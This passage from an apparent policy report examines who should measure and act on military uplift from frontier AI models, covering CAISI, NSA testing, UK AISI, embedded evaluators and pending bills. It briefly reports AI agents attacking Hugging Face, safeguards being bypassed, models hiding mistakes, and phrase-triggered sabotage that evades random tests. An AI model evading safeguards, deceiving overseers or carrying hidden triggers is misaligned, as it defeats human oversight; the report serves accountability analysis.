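Speed is another advantage of these testers. Developers release models every few months, and a tester that already has clearances, computers and a working relationship with the developers can start at once. Senator Budd (2026), who wrote to the White House to defend CAISI, called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

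These are good arguments for having the NSA run cyber tests. They are weaker arguments for letting its director set and apply the threshold, since officials from several departments could do that using the agency's results. They hardly apply to staff planning or logistics, where the relevant experts are elsewhere in the Pentagon. Liu proposes keeping the final decision with cleared agencies but bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, because the centres do not depend on money from the developers.

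### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should see. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that this helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

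If there was a complete halt, it was short. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* covers a Chinese model that CAISI finished testing on 8 July. CAISI judged the model's cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Results for two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, followed.

CAISI rarely published on American models even before June, according to NIST's list of the centre's announcements. Apart from a joint test with its British counterpart in late 2024, the single-model assessments on that list are of Chinese models. Almost nothing from the more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers has been made public. The pause may therefore have deprived readers of less information than the headlines implied, but it also made CAISI's habit of rarely publishing on American models look like policy.

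One useful measure of uplift is how much better the military's model is than the best model anyone can download. This is hard for outsiders to calculate because CAISI publishes scores for the downloadable models, but the NSA's assessments of the closed models are classified.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the White House briefed them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The framework states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. Defense One adds that the White House told developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models.

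The White House's AI testing framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But in November the government withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

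The secrecy matters particularly for the NSA, which both tests the models and uses them. The executive order allows the framework to include terms on how the government may use a model during the 30 days. Nobody outside the process can tell whether those terms limit the agency to testing or let it begin using the model for intelligence work on the first day.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". There is some evidence for this. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly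 act against its policies, including the policy that no supplier should be able to disable or degrade a system the military relies on. A developer with defence contracts would think carefully before turning down the NSA, but it can still legally do so, which makes "licensing system" too strong a description.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simple measure, such as computing power or general capability, that developers could use to tell whether a review applies to them. This would address the complaint about uncertainty with little risk to security, but it would not show whether the tester had judged a model fairly.

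### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain keeps testing and use further apart. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute neither collects intelligence nor buys models for the armed forces, but it has close ties to organisations that do. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. When ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

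Someone from GCHQ could therefore influence what the institute tests, or learn of a result early, much as the NSA could through TRAINS. The main difference is that no British intelligence chief has formal power to label a model under a secret threshold. Britain's government also has less to gain from assessing the leading models favourably, since American companies make most of them. However, the institute depends on those companies for early access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

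UK AISI also publishes findings on closed American models, which provide part of the comparison missing from CAISI's reports. Its analysis of AI trends found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. It also found that GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model it had tested, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. CAISI had concluded much the same about GLM-5.2. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but their agreement is still more reassuring than a single classified score.

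Those results concern cyber attack, and Britain has no published test of conventional military uplift either. Even the cyber results may become harder to obtain. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unknown whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute, now the main official source of public findings on these models, could lose early access to them.

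## Whether developers, states or outsiders should judge

No candidate to judge military uplift has everything it needs. Britain's AI Security Institute can test American models before release only while American companies allow it. Developers have the models, the Pentagon has the officers and classified information, and independent evaluators have to ask for access to both. Judging uplift also means measuring what a model adds and deciding whether a gain of that size is acceptable, and a body well suited to the measurement may be poorly suited to the decision.

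### Developers

Developers have access to a model before anyone else, which can matter for assessment. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, gives an example in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that outsiders need the same access as employees, which would let them assess models early too. Early access also matters less for military uplift, which depends on the finished version that officers receive.

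A developer's staff are probably better than anyone at getting its model to perform well, but they may not know which results would matter in a war. Suppose a model can estimate from shipping records how many missiles a foreign navy has left. An engineer might record this as a decent score in logistics, while an intelligence officer who knows that the navy's whole war plan depends on that stock would consider it the most important result of the test. A developer can employ people with security clearances, but those employees cannot publish what they learn.

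Speed is a reason to have developers run automated tests, which they can start the day a model is ready. But a trial with hundreds of officers would take a developer as long as anyone else, and the developer would have to borrow the officers from its customer.

Finally, the public would have to trust the developer's account of the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report on it. Its criteria for these evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, conditions its own testers could hardly meet.

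Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails should constrain a military. Khlaaf also distrusts the companies' risk forecasts, but this objection would apply even if the forecasts were accurate.

### States

Governments answer to voters, legislatures and courts for their use of force, which is a strong reason to let them decide what their armed forces may do with a model. It is a weaker reason to let them measure the model's effect without outside assessors, because few people can hold officials to account for a figure that is classified. Members of the relevant congressional committees may see the figure, but they cannot discuss it in public.

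The Pentagon depended on Claude while it was the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, so it would also have failed Anthropic's test of independence. An official who judged Claude unsafe for planning would have been recommending that colleagues give up a tool they used every day. The disputed draft of OpenAI's contract made the testing, evaluation and refinement of the Mission Models a single deliverable, so the people checking the product would have been helping to improve it for the customer.

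A state can in principle compel a developer to cooperate, but the present American testing arrangements are voluntary. The government has instead used other powers, with less careful assessment. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how a Commerce Department order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models, one for 18 days. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. It is unclear whether anyone else checked the claim first, and Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argues that Congress has to create both a credible evaluator and the authority to act on its findings, because each is of limited use alone.

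### Whether anyone can judge an opaque model

At a hearing on 30 July 2026 in the California case over Anthropic's designation, government lawyers raised a more basic doubt about the Pentagon's ability to judge AI models. They argued that the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This argument helped the government's case because the department has to trust the supplier if it cannot inspect the product.

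The lawyers were right that nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, but how much this matters depends on what the tester is looking for.

If testers try n randomly chosen requests and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3 per cent for a thousand requests. Random testing gives little protection against sabotage, because someone could train a model to fail only when a request contains a particular phrase, which random tests would almost never include.

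Military uplift is much easier to test for, because it is an average gain over ordinary tasks. Researchers can estimate an average without knowing how the model produces its answers, just as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands why. The Pentagon already compares Claude's answers with those of other models and of people, though it may do this badly or keep the results secret.

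Developers, like states and outsiders, cannot interpret their models' weights. But they know what data and training methods they used, which gives them some advantage in looking for hidden behaviour. The advantage is small for assessing uplift, which all three have to judge mainly by watching what people accomplish with the model.

### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators have no model to sell. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit and its staff will not accept payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

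Some evaluators have closer commercial ties. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Outsiders can also have defence customers, since Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that sells its services to the US military.

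Even an unpaid evaluator can lose its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

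Despite its ties, METR has published criticism of Anthropic, including a finding that a risk report did not adequately support one of its main claims. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, since METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but cannot delay its release.

### The terms of the 2026 arrangements

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a promise too. Six METR staff began work at Anthropic in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.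 One of them, Apollo Research, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with "employee-like" access, using company equipment | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up AI research | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed; a test of its monitoring is also planned | OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure periods |
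| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Whether models try to subvert human control | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Results on released models only; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
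| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more later, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

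Apollo also can't easily publish what it learns in conversation, because either OpenAI has to confirm it formally or Apollo has to establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise.

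OpenAI, the company under assessment, also set much of the agenda. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR will set its own priorities within it.

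The agreements do protect some findings that could embarrass the developer. Transluce will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator with similar terms could ask to test OpenAI's Mission Models. If OpenAI refused, the public would at least know that nobody independent had examined them.

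In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. An assessment of military uplift would be subject to both the company's redactions and the government's classification rules, and the government might not let the evaluator reveal that anything was missing.

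As announced, none of these arrangements covers military capability or the model versions on classified networks. OpenAI's first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". METR's programme concerns the loss of human control over AI. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, specialises in biological risks.

Evaluators would need more than a new clause in their agreements to assess military capability. METR's staff at Anthropic can see roughly what an employee can, and Anthropic's own employees cannot see what Claude does on classified networks. Transluce's agreement presents a different problem, because a model that OpenAI supplied only to the Pentagon would probably not count as released. The evaluators would also need officers to serve as test subjects and people who understand military planning. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman,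 head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access in evaluation generally.

### Allied and international assessment

An ally could provide a second opinion from outside the Pentagon. Rasser proposes that the United States and its allies start by recognising each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards and eventually align their export controls. He would build this on an existing network of ten governments that work on measuring AI, adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. The allies mostly use American models, and he argues that most of their institutes lack the access, computing power and cleared staff to review such models on their own.

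Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test. This would save companies time and money, but it could remove the benefit of having two testers. For example, if Britain had accepted CAISI's result on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it would have added no new evidence.

Allies also have their own interests. A government that buys the same models for its forces may share the Pentagon's enthusiasm for them. France has a domestic supplier in Mistral AI, which could gain customers if an American model looked dangerous. Allied testers may also rely on the same few experts. METR belongs to a NIST consortium, works with Britain's institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so if those three bodies agreed, their conclusions might not be independent.

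A body that included China could, in theory, reassure each side that the other was not hiding a large gain. But it would struggle to get the evidence, because neither military would want to show a rival how its headquarters plans a war.

### What each remedy would fix

A conflict of interest can affect what a developer reports even if every statement is true. Suppose a developer tests a government-specific model in a planning trial with 50 officers per group. It could truthfully tell the Pentagon that officers using the model produced 38 per cent more workable plans, and tell the public that it found no statistically significant uplift.

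The easiest remedy is to publish the methods even if the results stay secret. Readers who knew how small this trial was would give the public statement little weight. Apollo has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Rasser would require a government tester to publish unclassified findings. However, a developer can use detailed methods to train its model for the test, and foreign states can learn from them which tasks a military cares about. Publishing the methods also leaves the trial in the hands of the same people, who still have the same reasons to favour one result.

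Developers could also disclose their defence revenue and any exceptions to their usage policies, much as medical journals ask authors to declare their financial ties. Disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest, but in this example the public would learn that the company had a customer for the capability it was playing down. The revenue figure might be falsely reassuring, because it would not show the contracts the company hoped to win. A list of exceptions would be more useful, because it would show evaluators which tasks to test. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, but the terms Transluce has published do not require OpenAI to declare its own defence income. Disclosure would cost little money, though a list of exceptions could reveal what an intelligence agency is working on.

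Reviewers with security clearances could read both of the company's statements and check them against the data. In her proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu names four federally funded centres that could assess the government's cyber testing standards, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the research organisation MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities.

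Those defence contracts are also the plan's weakness as a remedy for military uplift. The Pentagon would choose the reviewers from organisations it already funds, so they would be independent of the AI developer but not of its customer. The NSA, for example, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. The reviewers could still catch a bad baseline or a trial that was too small, which is an improvement on having no outside check.

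Separating testing from purchasing would address the buyer's conflict of interest more directly. Congress did this for weapons in 1983, when it created a Pentagon testing office whose director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The recent cuts to that office show how easily a secretary can weaken a tester inside the department. Rasser proposes a separate agency, established by law and built around CAISI, whose leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. Congress would fund the agency directly so that it would not depend on industry fees, and GAO would review its work. Rasser also wants several competing outside evaluators, and cooling-off rules for staff who move between the agency and companies.

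In the example, such an agency could run its own trial instead of relying on the company's figures. It would probably need a larger trial, because Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government and would not let a restriction continue without an independently validated finding. A gain that could be due to chance would hardly meet that standard. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. The agency would still have to borrow officers from the military to measure uplift, and Rasser would let it borrow staff from the NSA, which uses the models. It could also become reluctant to revise its earlier judgements, or give way to a president who wanted a particular answer.

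Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, could compare what a company told its customer with what it told the public. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors. Such an inquiry would come after the event and would need investigators who understand model testing. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that touches on sensitive operations, although the law requires a report to Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Investigators would also need a standard for judging officials. If no rule requires anyone to measure military uplift, an inspector general could find that officials had followed the rules without knowing what the model added.

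## Who could act on a finding of military uplift

Suppose a frontier developer runs a large, careful trial of a new model. Ten officers using the model can plan an operation in one day, while forty officers using their ordinary software and a free AI model need four days to write a plan of the same quality. The new model reduces the work from 160 officer-days to 10. The laws, contracts and directives that would apply to this hypothetical finding are real.

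The right response to a finding of military uplift depends on the aim. To keep the uplift from an adversary's general staff, someone has to control who can obtain the model or its weights. To limit how a country's own military uses the model, someone needs authority over that military, for example through a statute or a contract term that the military can't drop. To stop a cartel or a mercenary company from planning attacks with the model, someone has to identify the customers, monitor their requests and cut off access for some of them.

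### The developer

The developer sees the result first and may delay the model, sell it only to selected customers, or release it with filters that block military planning. A developer with one of the 2025 agreements has to brief the Pentagon on how its models perform, so it could not easily hide the finding from the Pentagon.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking capabilities. Its stated grounds did not include conventional war. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that only some agencies had the model, including the NSA and CAISI, while the White House was still negotiating over access. Anthropic did not publish its tests of the model on intelligence work until September.

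The precedent only partly applies to the planning model. Holding back a model that finds software flaws gives manufacturers time to repair them, so the public may be safer when the model is released. No similar repair protects a country from an enemy staff that plans faster. Delaying a planning model would mostly postpone the gain for whoever had to wait.

The restriction may well have kept Mythos Preview from criminals for a time, but it gave the NSA, which is part of the military, a head start over the civilian agency CISA. It also left room for a competitor, OpenAI, which Axios reports was quickly approaching federal, state and foreign governments with its own product, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

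Filters would be hard to design because much of military planning looks like ordinary logistics. A supermarket chain might ask how to move 200 lorries through two ports in three days, and a brigade might ask the same question by describing its armoured vehicles as freight. A filter strict enough to stop the brigade would also block many legitimate commercial requests.

A developer would lose little by refusing to write invasion plans for the public, and one scandal involving a cartel could do it considerable harm. It has much less reason to refuse the Pentagon, which is a customer and has already punished one supplier for setting limits.

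### The Pentagon

The Pentagon would probably treat the finding as a reason to buy the model. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). By December the department was setting near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

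If the developer withheld the model, the Pentagon would look for another. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Axios that the command was building systems that can switch between models from any vendor or country, including "an open-source made-in-China model".

The Pentagon could also limit itself by writing into the contract that a model must show its sources for every target it proposes, or by ordering commanders to have a second team check each plan. But it could drop such rules as easily as it made them.

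The US Department of Defense's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler, a Congressional Research Service analyst cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this does not mean a person must control the weapon by hand. A person might judge the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

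Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before forces use the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason and the expected duration. The act does not require a further notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

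None of this would apply to the planning model as long as it only wrote plans and officers decided what to do with them. If the Pentagon connected the model to drones that then chose and attacked targets without further human involvement, the combined system would need the reviews. The directive dates from January 2023. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days and review it every year.

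Another check is the legal review of new weapons under the law of armed conflict. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to decide whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. Its lawyers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether forces can aim it at a specific target, and whether a treaty bans it.

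A legal review of new weapons would usually not cover planning software, because it is not a weapon. A lawyer could argue that a model that changes how a headquarters chooses its targets is a new "method of warfare", but the review would then assess whether using the model is lawful, not how much military uplift it provides. If it is lawful to attack a bridge after four days of planning, the attack does not become unlawful because the planning took one day.

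Faster planning could still weaken the legal checks on each attack. The forty officers, working in four teams of ten, could write 16 plans in the time one used to take. A legal adviser who had four eight-hour days to examine one plan would then have two hours for each.

Congress has told the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses, but the timetable is slow. Under the 2026 act, a team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a planning tool for a few small staffs would not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues make the broader objection that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

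### The White House and the Commerce Department

The government's new testing process would probably not detect military uplift, because Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber capability. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, told the administration that the order offered a blueprint for addressing other national security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). If officials extended the testing to military planning, they could see the model before its public release, but only if the developer agreed.

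The president commands the armed forces and could limit their use of the model with a single memorandum. The June memorandum on national security AI instead directed agencies to adopt frontier models without delay. The Commerce Department has no authority over how the Pentagon plans a war, but it can restrict foreign access through export controls, which require a licence before listed technology goes abroad.

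Officials disagree about AI, but not about whether American forces might gain too much from it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that after Mythos appeared, the White House discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government. Economic advisers worried that new rules would complicate the use of AI, while security officials worried about a major AI-enabled cyber attack. Both groups would probably want to keep the planning model from China and give it to the US Army.

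### Congress and the Banks–Gillibrand bill

Congress can forbid a use, attach conditions to funding or demand reports. It might learn of a finding through the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which must report by 31 January 2027 on how advanced AI would affect military operations. The act that created the committee gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

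In October 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed new reporting duties for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The 18-page bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue the regulations. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists the main terms:

- The rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more that also meet some other conditions.
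- Each company would report its security practices, who has access to its model weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked.
- It would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- It would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them.
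- It would report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

Senator Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Senator Banks stressed theft by adversaries and threats from insiders. Both concerns support the same reporting duties, which may help the bill, but neither senator was proposing to limit what the armed forces gain from a model.

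The $100 million threshold could include or exclude most of the market, depending on how the rules count a deal's value. The four 2025 agreements exceed it if their ceilings count, but fall far short if only the money committed at signing counts. A developer whose model reached the Pentagon inside Palantir's software might also argue that it had no large deal of its own.

The seven-day limit allows more delay than it appears to, because it starts only when the company concludes that a problem is material. If engineers notice a model hiding its mistakes on 1 March, but the company does not reach that conclusion until 20 March, its report is due on 27 March. A company that preferred not to report could delay the conclusion. Regulations could prevent this by starting the seven days when staff first record the behaviour.

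The hypothetical finding would probably not trigger a report, because the customer bought the model to plan operations quickly when officers ask it to. If the developer did report the finding, the report would go to the Pentagon, which would welcome it.

Banks and Gillibrand had only proposed the bill when Vincent wrote about it on 8 October. It needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature to become law. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks had worked on a similar reporting duty in the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so including the duty in it would be a good way to enact it.

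Other bills share its focus on incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require companies to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. For the most serious threats, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours, according to the news site PYMNTS. The reports would at least reach someone other than the customer. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the broader FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports within 72 hours and create a public register of large developers. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's supporters was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September.

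Gillibrand's own bill from June comes closest to covering the planning model. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require realistic testing, then a senior official's written approval, for any "high-consequence" use of AI. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use, with a summary of the tests, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The bill always counts support for lethal targeting as high-consequence. It mentions "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" in a definition but leaves it off the compulsory list, so the defence secretary would decide whether a planning tool qualified. Even if it did, the tests would not have to compare officers with and without the model. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

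### The annual defence bill

The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would turn the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law. The weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets and let people supervise and stop them (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon's testing office would check how the systems perform in realistic conditions, although the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

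In a less conspicuous clause, the Senate Armed Services Committee asks the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes "essential warfighter skills". This matters for measuring uplift because, if officers forget how to plan without a model, the unaided group in a trial will do worse each year. In the invented case, unaided officers might take six days instead of four. The model would then appear to save 230 officer-days instead of 150, even though it had not improved.

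The House version would do less. It would have the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and set up an AI incident-reporting programme. Contractors who report in good faith would have some protection, but *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* notes that it only prevents punishment "on the basis of that report alone", so a customer with a second complaint could still act against them. Representative Jackson of Texas also offered an amendment on insider threats at AI contractors. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), asks the defence secretary for guidance and states that contractors do not have to follow it. The Banks–Gillibrand bill also includes voluntary guidance, but adds the compulsory reports.

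By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative database. The final act could drop or rewrite any of these clauses.

### Courts and allies

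A court could act on the finding only if someone sued, and it would see only the evidence that the parties produced. The developer could sue if the government punished it for publishing the result, and a newspaper could sue for the records. A citizen whose only complaint was that faster planning made war more likely would almost certainly fail, because American courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue because they had not shown that it was certain to affect them. Injury from better staff planning is even harder to show, and many of the victims would be abroad.

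Allied governments would learn what the US government or the developer chose to tell them, plus anything Britain's AI Security Institute found itself. They can set rules for their own forces. Britain and France have joined the 1977 protocol, so they must review new weapons and methods of warfare. Allies also have some influence in joint operations, because NATO members often attach national conditions to the troops they contribute. A government could refuse to let its pilots fly missions planned by a model unless its own officers had checked them. It would probably also want the model, because a headquarters that takes four days to plan would find it hard to work with one that takes a day.

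### Power and motive

The three aims do not have equally good prospects.

| Aim | Powers needed | Who has them | Do they want to use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the gain to adversaries | Control over foreign access, secure weights | The White House, the Commerce Department, developers of closed models | Yes, though sales abroad pull the other way |
| Stop private groups from misusing the model | Checks on customers, filters, account closures, criminal law | Developers of closed models, police, prosecutors | Yes |
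| Limit one's own military | Binding rules, and access to check that the military follows them | Congress, the president, the Pentagon | Seldom, and hardly at all for planning |

Once anyone can download a comparable model, it becomes much harder to keep the military gain from adversaries and private groups. Until then, at least one actor has the means and a reason to try.

Nobody has both the power and the desire to limit their own country's military. The Pentagon and the president have the power but want the gain in military capability. A developer may want a limit, as Anthropic did on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can switch to another developer. Allies can set conditions only on their own participation, and courts need a law to apply.

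Congress comes closest to being an exception. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted limits on autonomous weapons that leading Democrats had drafted, so members of both parties will sometimes restrict the armed forces. But those limits cover machines that kill without enough human judgement and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. None of the proposals discussed here would restrict a model simply because it helped human staff work much faster, and a member who voted for such a restriction would have to justify making American officers plan more slowly than Chinese ones.

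That is a fair objection to a cap on speed, but Congress could set a different kind of limit. The new model saves three days on each plan, which a commander could use to launch more operations or to check the target list again and look for civilians near each site. Congress could require some of the saved time to go into checking, without restricting the model itself. To write such a rule sensibly, its members would need to know how much time the model saves, and neither the developer nor the Pentagon now has a clear duty to tell them.

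## Export controls on model weights and access

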